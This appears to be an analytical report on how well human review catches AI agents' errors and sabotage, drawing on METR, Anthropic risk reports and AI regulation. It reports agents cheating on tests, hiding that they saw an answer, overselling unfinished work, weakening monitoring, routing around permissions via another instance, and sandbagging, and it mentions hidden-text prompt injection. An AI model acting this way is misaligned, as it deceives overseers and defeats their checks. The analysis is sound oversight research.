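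Another case would have been much harder to spot. An agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a question it was supposed to estimate, then deliberately widened the uncertainty range around its own estimate so that the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". An approver would have seen a sensible estimate with a sensible margin of error. However carefully they reviewed the submission, they could have detected the deception only from the record of the agent's actions.

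Secure AI Now reports that 16% of the successful runs on the hardest tasks in METR's tests involved cheating. A person who approved every run that appeared to succeed would have been wrong about one time in six. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" deceived or overreached to complete the task or appear to. This is a problem for human review because reviewers are least able to tell whether the work is right on hard tasks. METR also writes that it knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain long-term power.

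None of the agents in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all of the cases. The shop therefore has reason to keep a full log that the agent can't edit and to have a person or program read it.

But this result partly follows from how METR found the cases, which was by searching transcripts and published documents. If an agent had removed all the evidence from its transcript, METR would not have found the case. The finding is therefore much better support for the claim that the known cases left traces than for the claim that agents leave traces in general.

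### How often it happens

The 44 cases can't show how often such incidents occur. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that asked to stay anonymous. Anthropic's large share may mean only that it publishes more. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the finer grading of severity.

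METR, which started collecting incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), says it can't rule out much more severe ones that companies didn't report or didn't notice. According to the report, the four participating companies could redact private information, and any of them could have left the project without the public hearing of it.

Case collections are even less useful for estimating a catch rate, because the attempts that reviewers miss are the hardest to find. Suppose agents try to mislead their reviewers 100 times. The reviewers stop 60 attempts, and investigators later discover five of the 40 that got through. In a collection of all 65 known cases, the reviewers would have stopped 92%. That implies a risk reduction factor of 13, when the true factor is 2.5.

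Even a developer that searches its own records can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which the company's models had broken into real systems by mistake. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered in August while staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. These incidents were break-ins, which should be easier to recognise afterwards than a misleading summary that a reviewer believed.

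Samples of ordinary work give better estimates of how often such incidents occur. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to review 8,600 transcripts of coding sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done or concealing an error. In 1.9%, the agent seriously weakened a monitoring or review process without permission. The overlap between the two groups is unclear, so between 1.9% and 3.7% of sessions had at least one of these problems. This range is far below the 37% of work reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim, mainly because it counts only severe cases.

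If each of the shop's 1,000 yearly changes took one session and the same rates applied, the engineer would face between 19 and 37 seriously misleading or review-weakening sessions a year. Such sessions would be a routine part of the job, unlike the rare event in July. The transcripts show what the agents did but not what the users then approved. Measuring how often users caught the problem would require following each of those sessions through to the final decision.

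## How AI developers count human review in their risk assessments

Some AI developers publish risk assessments arguing that the danger from their models is low enough to keep using and selling them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is partly about *sabotage*, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might hide a backdoor in code or alter the results of safety research.

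An engineer who notices a backdoor in a pull request can reject the request. To know how much risk this removes, Anthropic would need to know how often its engineers notice backdoors. Three of its reports cover the period when its model Claude took over most of the company's coding.

| | Pilot report, 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where review appears | Appendix on monitoring | Description of the threat; appendix on monitoring | Appendix, under "blocking interventions" |
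| Harm it could stop | Sabotage, such as backdoors in code | The same | Harm from a misaligned model in high-stakes work |
| What the reviewer sees | Pull requests | Pull requests | Pull requests |
| How the argument states the effect | One part of an "incomplete but nontrivial" set of safeguards | Sabotage "very unlikely" from weak models under heavy human review | Harm "likely" or "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, by all safeguards together |
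| Overall rating | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |

None of these statements is a catch rate.

### Review of a model that couldn't hide much

Anthropic wrote its 2025 sabotage risk report as practice for later obligations under its own safety policy (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In the full report (2025), Anthropic bases its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 on the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security. Anthropic warns that substantially weakening any one of these could substantially raise the risk. Its staff couldn't agree on a precise probability.

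Much of the monitoring's value depended on Opus 4's limited capabilities. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, so Anthropic expected complicated sabotage to fail visibly. In one test, models had to finish an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it couldn't avoid mentioning the harmful task.

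That is good evidence about Opus 4 but poor evidence about human reviewers, because an automated monitor caught the model in these tests, and it could read the model's reasoning, which a person reviewing a pull request may never see. Anthropic also doubted that it had drawn out the model's full ability to deceive. It found its evidence less reassuring about harm from a single action than about harm that requires sustained, reliable effort. A backdoor in one pull request is closer to a single action, since the reviewer may have only one chance to catch it.

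### Two scenarios in February

In its February report, Anthropic explains more clearly why human review matters by describing two extreme cases. In the first, models can't reliably do complex technical work, and people heavily review and revise what they produce. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely in this case. In the second, models routinely do significant technical work with very little human oversight, as a senior employee would. Anthropic considers serious sabotage "highly plausible" in that case, depending on the models' goals and how closely the company monitors them.

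A risk assessor can't use this comparison to tell how much review reduces risk, because the models become more capable between the two cases and people also stop checking. If sabotage by a weak model would be very unlikely even without review, the first case is no evidence that review works. A third case, with capable models and heavy review, would be useful.

Anthropic placed itself somewhere in between. It described Claude Opus 4.6, its main model at the time, as highly capable but not fully reliable at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. It used the model internally both with and without a person operating it.

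### Claude writes most of the code

Anthropic has since moved towards the second case. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, puts the share at about 80%. He adds in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that an internal agent merges more than half of all code.

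The volume of code changes makes it impractical for people to read them all. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Spending ten minutes on each would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each.

Anthropic's Claude Code team requires human approval for only some code changes. Agents test and review a change before anyone else sees it. Further automated reviews look for bugs and security problems, and any open finding blocks the change. A classifier then determines whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, though changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one human, who can be the author.

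If the person who asked an agent for a change is also the only person who reviews it, the approval may not be independent. For example, an agent might write a payment fix that can charge a customer twice, on the assumption that banks reject repeated charges. An engineer who requested the fix and shares that assumption would approve it.

Anthropic offers customers a similar arrangement. With *Claude Approvals*, a company writes a policy file that can set how many people must approve changes to each part of its code, and where Claude may approve. When several rules cover a change, the software applies the strictest. It reads the policy from the project's main version, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval.

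Readers of the August report therefore can't tell from the heading "PR reviews" how many people reviewed anything. Suppose the shop adopted the same system and sent 300 of its 1,000 changes to an engineer. If those 300 contained 30 of the 40 harmful changes, the other ten would never reach a person. If the engineer stopped 60% of the 30, that would stop 18 of the 40 and divide the risk by 1.8.

This could still be better than asking the engineer to read everything. An engineer who reviewed all 1,000 changes in the same hours might stop only 16 of the 40 harmful ones, or 40%. But the benefit depends on the classifier. If it sends the engineer only 15 of the harmful changes, the engineer stops nine.

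### What Anthropic measures instead

Wang reports that between June and September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This counts against the idea that less human reading must mean worse code. But if merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team reversed 20% more changes in total in September than in June.

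A more serious problem is that people reverse a change only after they notice something wrong with it. Reversals are a suitable measure of ordinary bugs, which people notice because they break things. But a model committing sabotage would try to write code that nobody has a reason to reverse, so sabotage could increase even as reversals fell.

Clinton reports a figure closer to what a risk assessment needs. Anthropic found that its current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had already got past the checks in use at the time, presumably including human review in most cases, so the figure is roughly a catch rate for faults that other checks missed. That rate determines how much an extra check reduces risk. Catching a third of those faults divides the remaining risk by 1.5.

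Even that may be generous. The reviewing agents can look up information about past incidents, and Clinton doesn't explain whether Anthropic withheld the relevant incidents when it made the estimate. He also says that agents with separate, narrow tasks don't share biases and blind spots. That claim seems too strong, since Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often made the same errors.

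People also check a sample of the automated approvals, and riskier ones are more likely to be selected. Clinton gives no sampling rate. If the rate were 5% and reviewers noticed 40% of the sabotage they looked at, a single sabotaged change would have a 2% chance of being caught. With twenty independent sabotaged changes, the chance of catching at least one would be about 33%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting repeated sabotage than at stopping a single backdoor, and the code may already be live by the time anyone reviews the sample.

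Clinton says a human review gate caught one agent's attempt to get around its permissions, as designed. The agent, which investigates incidents, lacked permission to change code, so after a model upgrade it messaged another Claude instance that had permission and asked it to push a fix. Clinton doesn't say what the reviewer saw or whether the fix would have done harm. The attempt probably looked odd, which would make it easier to catch than a plausible pull request. Anthropic responded by limiting what agents can access instead of relying on their instructions.

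Anthropic's security team tests new AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them before trusting them. Clinton doesn't publish the results or mention testing human reviewers the same way, although they would seem to need it as much. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. A reviewer may therefore miss that a harmless-looking change is dangerous in combination with other code.

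InfoQ also mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. By the earlier formula for resubmitted changes, a fault that stayed in the code would get past review about 39% of the time, even if each round had a 99% chance of catching it. In practice, the rounds probably dealt with different faults.

### "Likely to be mitigated"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims. The first four are mostly about the models, and include the claims that they probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The fifth claim introduces safeguards. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from misalignment the company knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some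 contexts. In the sixth claim, Anthropic lowers this to "somewhat likely" if unknown misalignment is pervasive.

The word "likely" could mean a wide range of risk reductions. If it means a 70% chance that the safeguards work, together they divide the risk by about 3.3, and if it means 90%, they divide it by 10. Both figures cover all the safeguards combined, so neither measures the effect of human review alone.

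The fifth claim also treats different harms separately, and review helps with some more than others. To prevent irreversible harm, the reviewer has to refuse the action before it happens, while a monitor that reads records afterwards may be enough for reversible harm. In *diffuse sandbagging*, a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks, such as safety research. Each pull request could still be correct and worth accepting, so even a reviewer who catches every backdoor might find nothing to refuse.

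The appendix entry on pull-request reviews takes up less than a page of the 186-page report. The account of monitoring after the fact runs to about six pages and includes a section on evaluations of the automated monitoring. The entry on pull-request reviews has no comparable section. Anthropic moved review from "monitoring" in the earlier reports to "blocking interventions" in this one. The new label makes sense if a refusal stops the merge, but it describes the purpose of review without showing how often review works.

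Earlier corrections show how easily readers can overestimate a safeguard. In April, Anthropic (2026) changed a risk assessment three days after its date to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system. If an agent can avoid a component that catches 90% of attacks, the whole system's catch rate could be much lower.

A safeguard also has to be running to reduce risk. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, Anthropic's filters to block help with biological weapons didn't run on conversations with about 50,000 outside contractors. In February, Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its risk rating for that period from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds further lapses in the August document, including agents with unmonitored access to sensitive resources.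 He still thinks better of Anthropic for disclosing so much.

Anthropic's investigation of the contractor conversations also relied on people reading what a model had selected. Claude Sonnet 5 scanned the human side of about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 that didn't, plus 30 random ones from the testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They could judge only conversations the model had flagged. The Next Web mentions no random sample of the others, which would have helped to show how many concerning conversations the model missed.

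### Claude reviews the report on Claude

For section 2.20 of the August report, Anthropic asked a model to review the assessment of its own risk. According to The Next Web, an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal chat channels, documents and code spent 24 minutes judging whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

Claude began by stating its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. First, one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment, when it could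 have published a less specific account.

Anthropic published the report despite the criticisms, which it called fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

The favourable verdict is weak evidence, because an untrustworthy model that wanted to look safe might call the section faithful as often as a trustworthy one would. Mythos 5 is the reviewer, so if the assessment is wrong because Mythos 5 is misaligned, the reviewer is misaligned too. This check is therefore most likely to fail when Anthropic most needs it. Two weeks after the report, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning as one of the problems behind recent incidents, including one involving Mythos 5.

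The criticisms are more useful because people can check them. Anthropic's staff can find out whether the data mechanism failed, whatever the model's reasons for mentioning it. Claude also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising the risk rating, which outsiders would otherwise have been unlikely to learn. But a model that wanted to win trust could offer a few true criticisms and leave out a worse one, so the list can't prove that nothing else was wrong.

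Anthropic also had Claude do the final review in the search for break-ins described earlier, reading the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, but this rules out only catch rates below about 47%. The result rules out even less if the staff who designed the search had those four cases in mind.

### METR's outside reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments five times since October 2025. For the first review, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further unpublished evidence.

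| Published | Subject | METR's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Agreed with the risk level but doubted some of the argument and evidence |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | February report, section on automated research | The section didn't adequately support its conclusion |
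| October 2026 | August report, section on misalignment | Agreed that risk was low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| November 2026 | August report, section on automated research | Agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR has mostly accepted the developers' risk ratings but criticised the reasons given for them. A rating can be right even if a safeguard used to justify it, such as human review, does very little.

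In the March review, METR (2026) relied partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence that catastrophe wasn't imminent, but it doesn't show who or what prevented one. It also depends on people noticing incidents, and Anthropic didn't discover a January break-in involving an early version of Opus 4.6 until August.

The section METR reviewed in May concerned the danger of AI rapidly speeding up research. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. In an updated version, METR (2026) judged that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk. Staff can report accurately how they use a model without knowing how often they miss its mistakes.

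In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) say their best guess is that the risk was low as of July. They attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

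Examples withheld from the public report also led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, the safety record so far is a poor test of the reviewers. Suppose a model's limited capabilities would keep its chance of causing a catastrophe in a year to 1 in 1,000 without safeguards, and human review halves that to 1 in 2,000. Most people would consider both risks low. If a more capable model raises the chance without safeguards to 1 in 20, halving it again leaves 1 in 40. Anthropic could operate the first model safely for years and still not know whether its reviewers could handle the second.

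For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the model under assessment had more access to the company's records than the outside reviewers did. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

METR had much more access for its November work, but readers got less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July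 models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The more research models do by themselves, the closer Anthropic gets to the second case in the February report.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts a human decision near the end of the process. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders, who decide. This resembles the senior release approval described at the start, where the approver reads other people's conclusions instead of code. The framework gives no figure for how often these leaders catch problems.

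The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies more openly on machines to address the risk that models might undermine human control. It proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an early defence, but says this may stop being enough once models can reason effectively in ways a monitor can't follow.

METR's pilot assessment from early 2026 is the closest thing to a comparison across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", which roughly means agents running inside a company but outside its control. Catching a double charge in a pull request is a different task, so a low risk of rogue deployment wouldn't imply a high catch rate for code reviewers.

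Microsoft has concentrated on how models should respond to people. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore can't yet count as a safeguard on any existing model.

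In October, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web. He thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

Nadella's rule would protect the probability that a refusal holds, which is the last factor in the earlier breakdown of the catch rate. In that example, 98% of refusals held, and the sign-off divided the risk by 2.1. That divisor would rise only to 2.2 if every refusal held, but it would fall to 1.4 if an agent bypassed half of them. The rule would prevent that loss, but the person would still need a reason to press stop.

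## How laws and regulators count human review

Developers decide how much weight to give human review, but laws can set its legal effect in advance. Some laws require review. Others exempt companies from stricter rules if they add a reviewer, which gives companies a reason to add one even if that person catches nothing.

| Rules | What human review changes | What the reviewer must be able to see | Proof that review catches errors |
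| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | It is a duty for high-risk systems | Enough to monitor the system and interpret its output | No catch rate required |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A decision that isn't solely automated avoids a general ban | Not specified | None required |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | A decision with meaningful human involvement avoids extra safeguards | The data and factors behind the decision, under draft guidance | None required, but companies should keep a record |
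| US guidance on clinical software | Software can avoid regulation as a medical device | The basis for each recommendation | Usability tests "in some cases" |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Nothing in law, since it only recommends practices | The agent's plans, tools and steps | None required |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk, including certain systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it, "as appropriate and proportionate".

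The powers to override and stop the system make a refusal more likely to hold. The other abilities should help an overseer notice a fault, but Article 14 doesn't require any evidence from outside the system. The shop's payment agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. If it did, an engineer who could read the code, refuse the change and switch off the agent would have most of what the article requires, and could still miss the double charge.

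Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness may not help much, since Skitka's students missed as many unannounced events even after someone had explained automation bias to them.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both would confirm 4%, which divides the risk by 25. At THERP's high level of dependence, which may suit two people comparing the same blurred photo, the second would confirm 60% of the false matches that the first confirmed. Both would then confirm 12% of all false matches, which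 divides the risk by only 8.3. Requiring separate verification should stop one person from just countersigning the other's decision, but the same poor photo could still mislead both.

Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can skip the second check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These authorities are probably among the main users of the technology.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The rules for high-risk AI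 inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists dates in 2030 for some systems used by public authorities and for parts of the EU's large IT systems. So there is no enforcement record yet to show what regulators will accept as effective oversight.

### When the recommendation is the decision

The GDPR already applies, and it gives companies a different reason to involve a person. Article 22 generally bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on that person's explicit consent. A company may avoid the ban altogether by putting a person between the machine and the decision.

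The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed this way out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

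The German court handling the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Producing the score is then unlawful unless an exception applies.

The court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, because it wouldn't have made a decision. The lender would have to explain its refusal but generally couldn't, because it doesn't have the information behind the score.

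An approver who relies on an agent's report is in much the same position as the lender. Suppose a bank's agent reads each loan application and writes a half-page report with a recommendation, and a loan officer sees only that report. The officer signs the refusal, but the agent has already chosen which facts the officer considers. If the agent left out a letter showing that the applicant had repaid a debt, the officer can neither correct the mistake nor explain it to the applicant. Under the court's reasoning, the agent's recommendation could itself count as the decision.

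That would extend the judgment, which concerned a numerical score from a separate company. When a bank's own agent writes the summary, the bank still holds the file, so the gap in protection is smaller. Article 22 wouldn't cover the shop's payment change, because that isn't a decision about a particular person.

The "draws strongly" test also differs from a catch rate because it measures how much the recommendation influences the outcome, and a strong influence is harmless if the recommendation is right. Risk assessors can still use the judgment to decide where to look, because if the approval nearly always follows the report, most of the protection has to come from checks on the report.

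*Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, applied the ruling to AI more generally and said that automated decisions "must not play a decisive role". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the regulator had in mind employers that use AI to pre-sort job applications and medical institutions that use it to find patients for a study. The firm expects businesses to have to show that their reviewers examine the AI's output independently. This would be harder to show than a click on a button, but it still wouldn't establish how many errors the reviewers catch.

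### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains the phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO says reviewers should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data and factors behind the decision, and have the authority to change it before it takes effect.

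The ICO says people should review every decision. It doesn't accept occasional spot checks, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. This standard is stricter than Anthropic's practice for code, where people check only a sample of the automated approvals.

Most employers the ICO engaged with about recruitment software thought their tools only supported decisions, because a manager reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In its case study, the software labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager made the final click.

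Suppose the software wrongly labels 30 good candidates red and 10 poor ones green. A manager who reviews only the greens can catch at most 10 of the 40 errors, however carefully they read. The payment engineer who investigates failed tests and accepts whatever passes will miss any test that wrongly passed, because the machine's label again determines what the person checks.

Giving the reviewer the same file as the machine may not be enough either. Hopkins describes a litigant who hid tiny white text in court filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The court wasn't using AI to decide, so the text had no effect. But a job applicant could do the same in a CV, and a recruiter who opened the file would see nothing to explain the green label.

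If a decision is solely automated and significant, the company must tell the person affected, let them respond and contest it, and provide a human review if they ask. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends monitoring how often reviewers change these decisions, because frequent changes may mean that the system is performing badly. Infrequent changes are as hard to interpret as a high approval rate, and the draft guidance doesn't recommend planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

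The details could still change. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a guide from the law firm Kennedys, advises companies to watch for further legislation defining "meaningful" involvement.

### Can the clinician check the basis?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed rules on what a reviewer needs to see. It regulates much medical software as a device, but the law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which isn't binding, explains when the exemption applies. The software must work with ordinary medical information and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement. Under the fourth criterion, the professional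 must be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram report, and its makers disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It still fails the fourth criterion because the clinician can't tell which information from the patient's record it used, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables mattered most. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression, fails because it doesn't provide the full clinical studies or identify the ones that best match the patient.

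To meet this standard, a pull request would have to disclose that all 42 tests used a simulated bank, list the simulation's assumptions about late answers, and link to the bank's documentation. The engineer would then have a fair chance of finding the double charge. The FDA also recommends that software alert users to missing or unexpected input data. Similarly, the agent would list what it hadn't tested, though the engineer would still depend on the agent to make that list complete.

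The FDA also doesn't extend the exemption to software for critical, urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease can qualify, but one that raises an alarm about sepsis can't. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the FDA for not making clear which decisions are time-critical. The test doesn't account for the clinician's workload, though a doctor with forty patients to see may have no more time to read clinical studies than one treating an emergency.

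Software developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases". Such a test could show that clinicians can find and understand the basis of a recommendation without measuring how often they reject a wrong one. Clinicians who understand the basis can still often accept a wrong recommendation. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians usually gave up a correct answer when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong one.

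The exemption is also all or nothing. Suppose one program is wrong 10% of the time but shows the basis for its recommendations well enough for clinicians to catch 60% of its errors, which leaves 4%. Another is wrong only 2% of the time, but clinicians can't see the basis for its recommendations and catch none of its errors. The FDA would regulate only the second program as a device, even though it causes half as many mistakes. That may be justified, because nobody outside the company would know about the 2% without the evidence that the FDA can require for devices. But the first company never has to show that clinicians catch 60% of its program's errors.

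### Guidance for agents

Guidance specific to agents is newer and mostly voluntary. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The last is human oversight, which includes live monitoring, review of actions in batches, and oversight with help from other AI systems, as well as approval at defined points.

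They also describe a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. The payment change might not trigger any of them, because it is a short edit to code that retries a charge, and the shop can refund a customer. If the agent itself judges what is high-stakes, its mistaken belief that the change is safe could mislead the approver or keep the change from reaching one.

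This guidance gives more weight than the older rules to the risk that reviewers are tired or misled. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to a US government consultation. Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. The technical measures in the report include an IBM framework in which separate agents monitor the main one, so that people don't have to rely on its own account. Singapore's authority also recommends running the off switch on a system that the agent can't tamper with.

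The weakest part is probably the idea that agents should earn more freedom by performing reliably. This is sensible if somebody measures performance independently, but a company might use its approval records instead. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes are harmful. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful changes refuses 36, while one who catches 10% refuses four. If neither refuses any good changes, the agent appears to be right 96.4% of the time with the first reviewer and 99.6% with the second, so the company with the worse reviewer would relax its checks first.

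Bengio and colleagues also limit the controls in their principles to agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. They exclude agents that work exactly as engineered while effectively pursuing misaligned goals, so a developer couldn't cite the human oversight principle as an answer to the sabotage considered in Anthropic's risk reports.

### Green and Elish on what oversight rules do

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that these policies can also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets the agencies and vendors responsible avoid accountability when the algorithms fail.

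Suppose an agency would reject an algorithm that is wrong 10% of the time, but adopts it with a human reviewer because it expects the reviewer to catch 90% of the errors, leaving only 1% of decisions wrong. If the reviewer catches 39% of the errors, as the programmers did with hidden faults, 6.1% of decisions will be wrong. The reviewer has reduced the errors, but the agency wouldn't have used the algorithm without one.

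Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify the choice, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get approval from the public or its representatives.

His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too general for the experiments covered here, in which catch rates ranged from about 14% to 60% or more depending on the task and the evidence. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rule. The ICO's findings fit it fairly well, though, since employers said their software was only supporting decisions because their managers were involved.

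Madeleine Clare Elish focuses more on what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators received much of the blame, although the panel had misled them about a crucial fact. An engineer who approves the double charge after reading 42 passing tests could be blamed in the same way.

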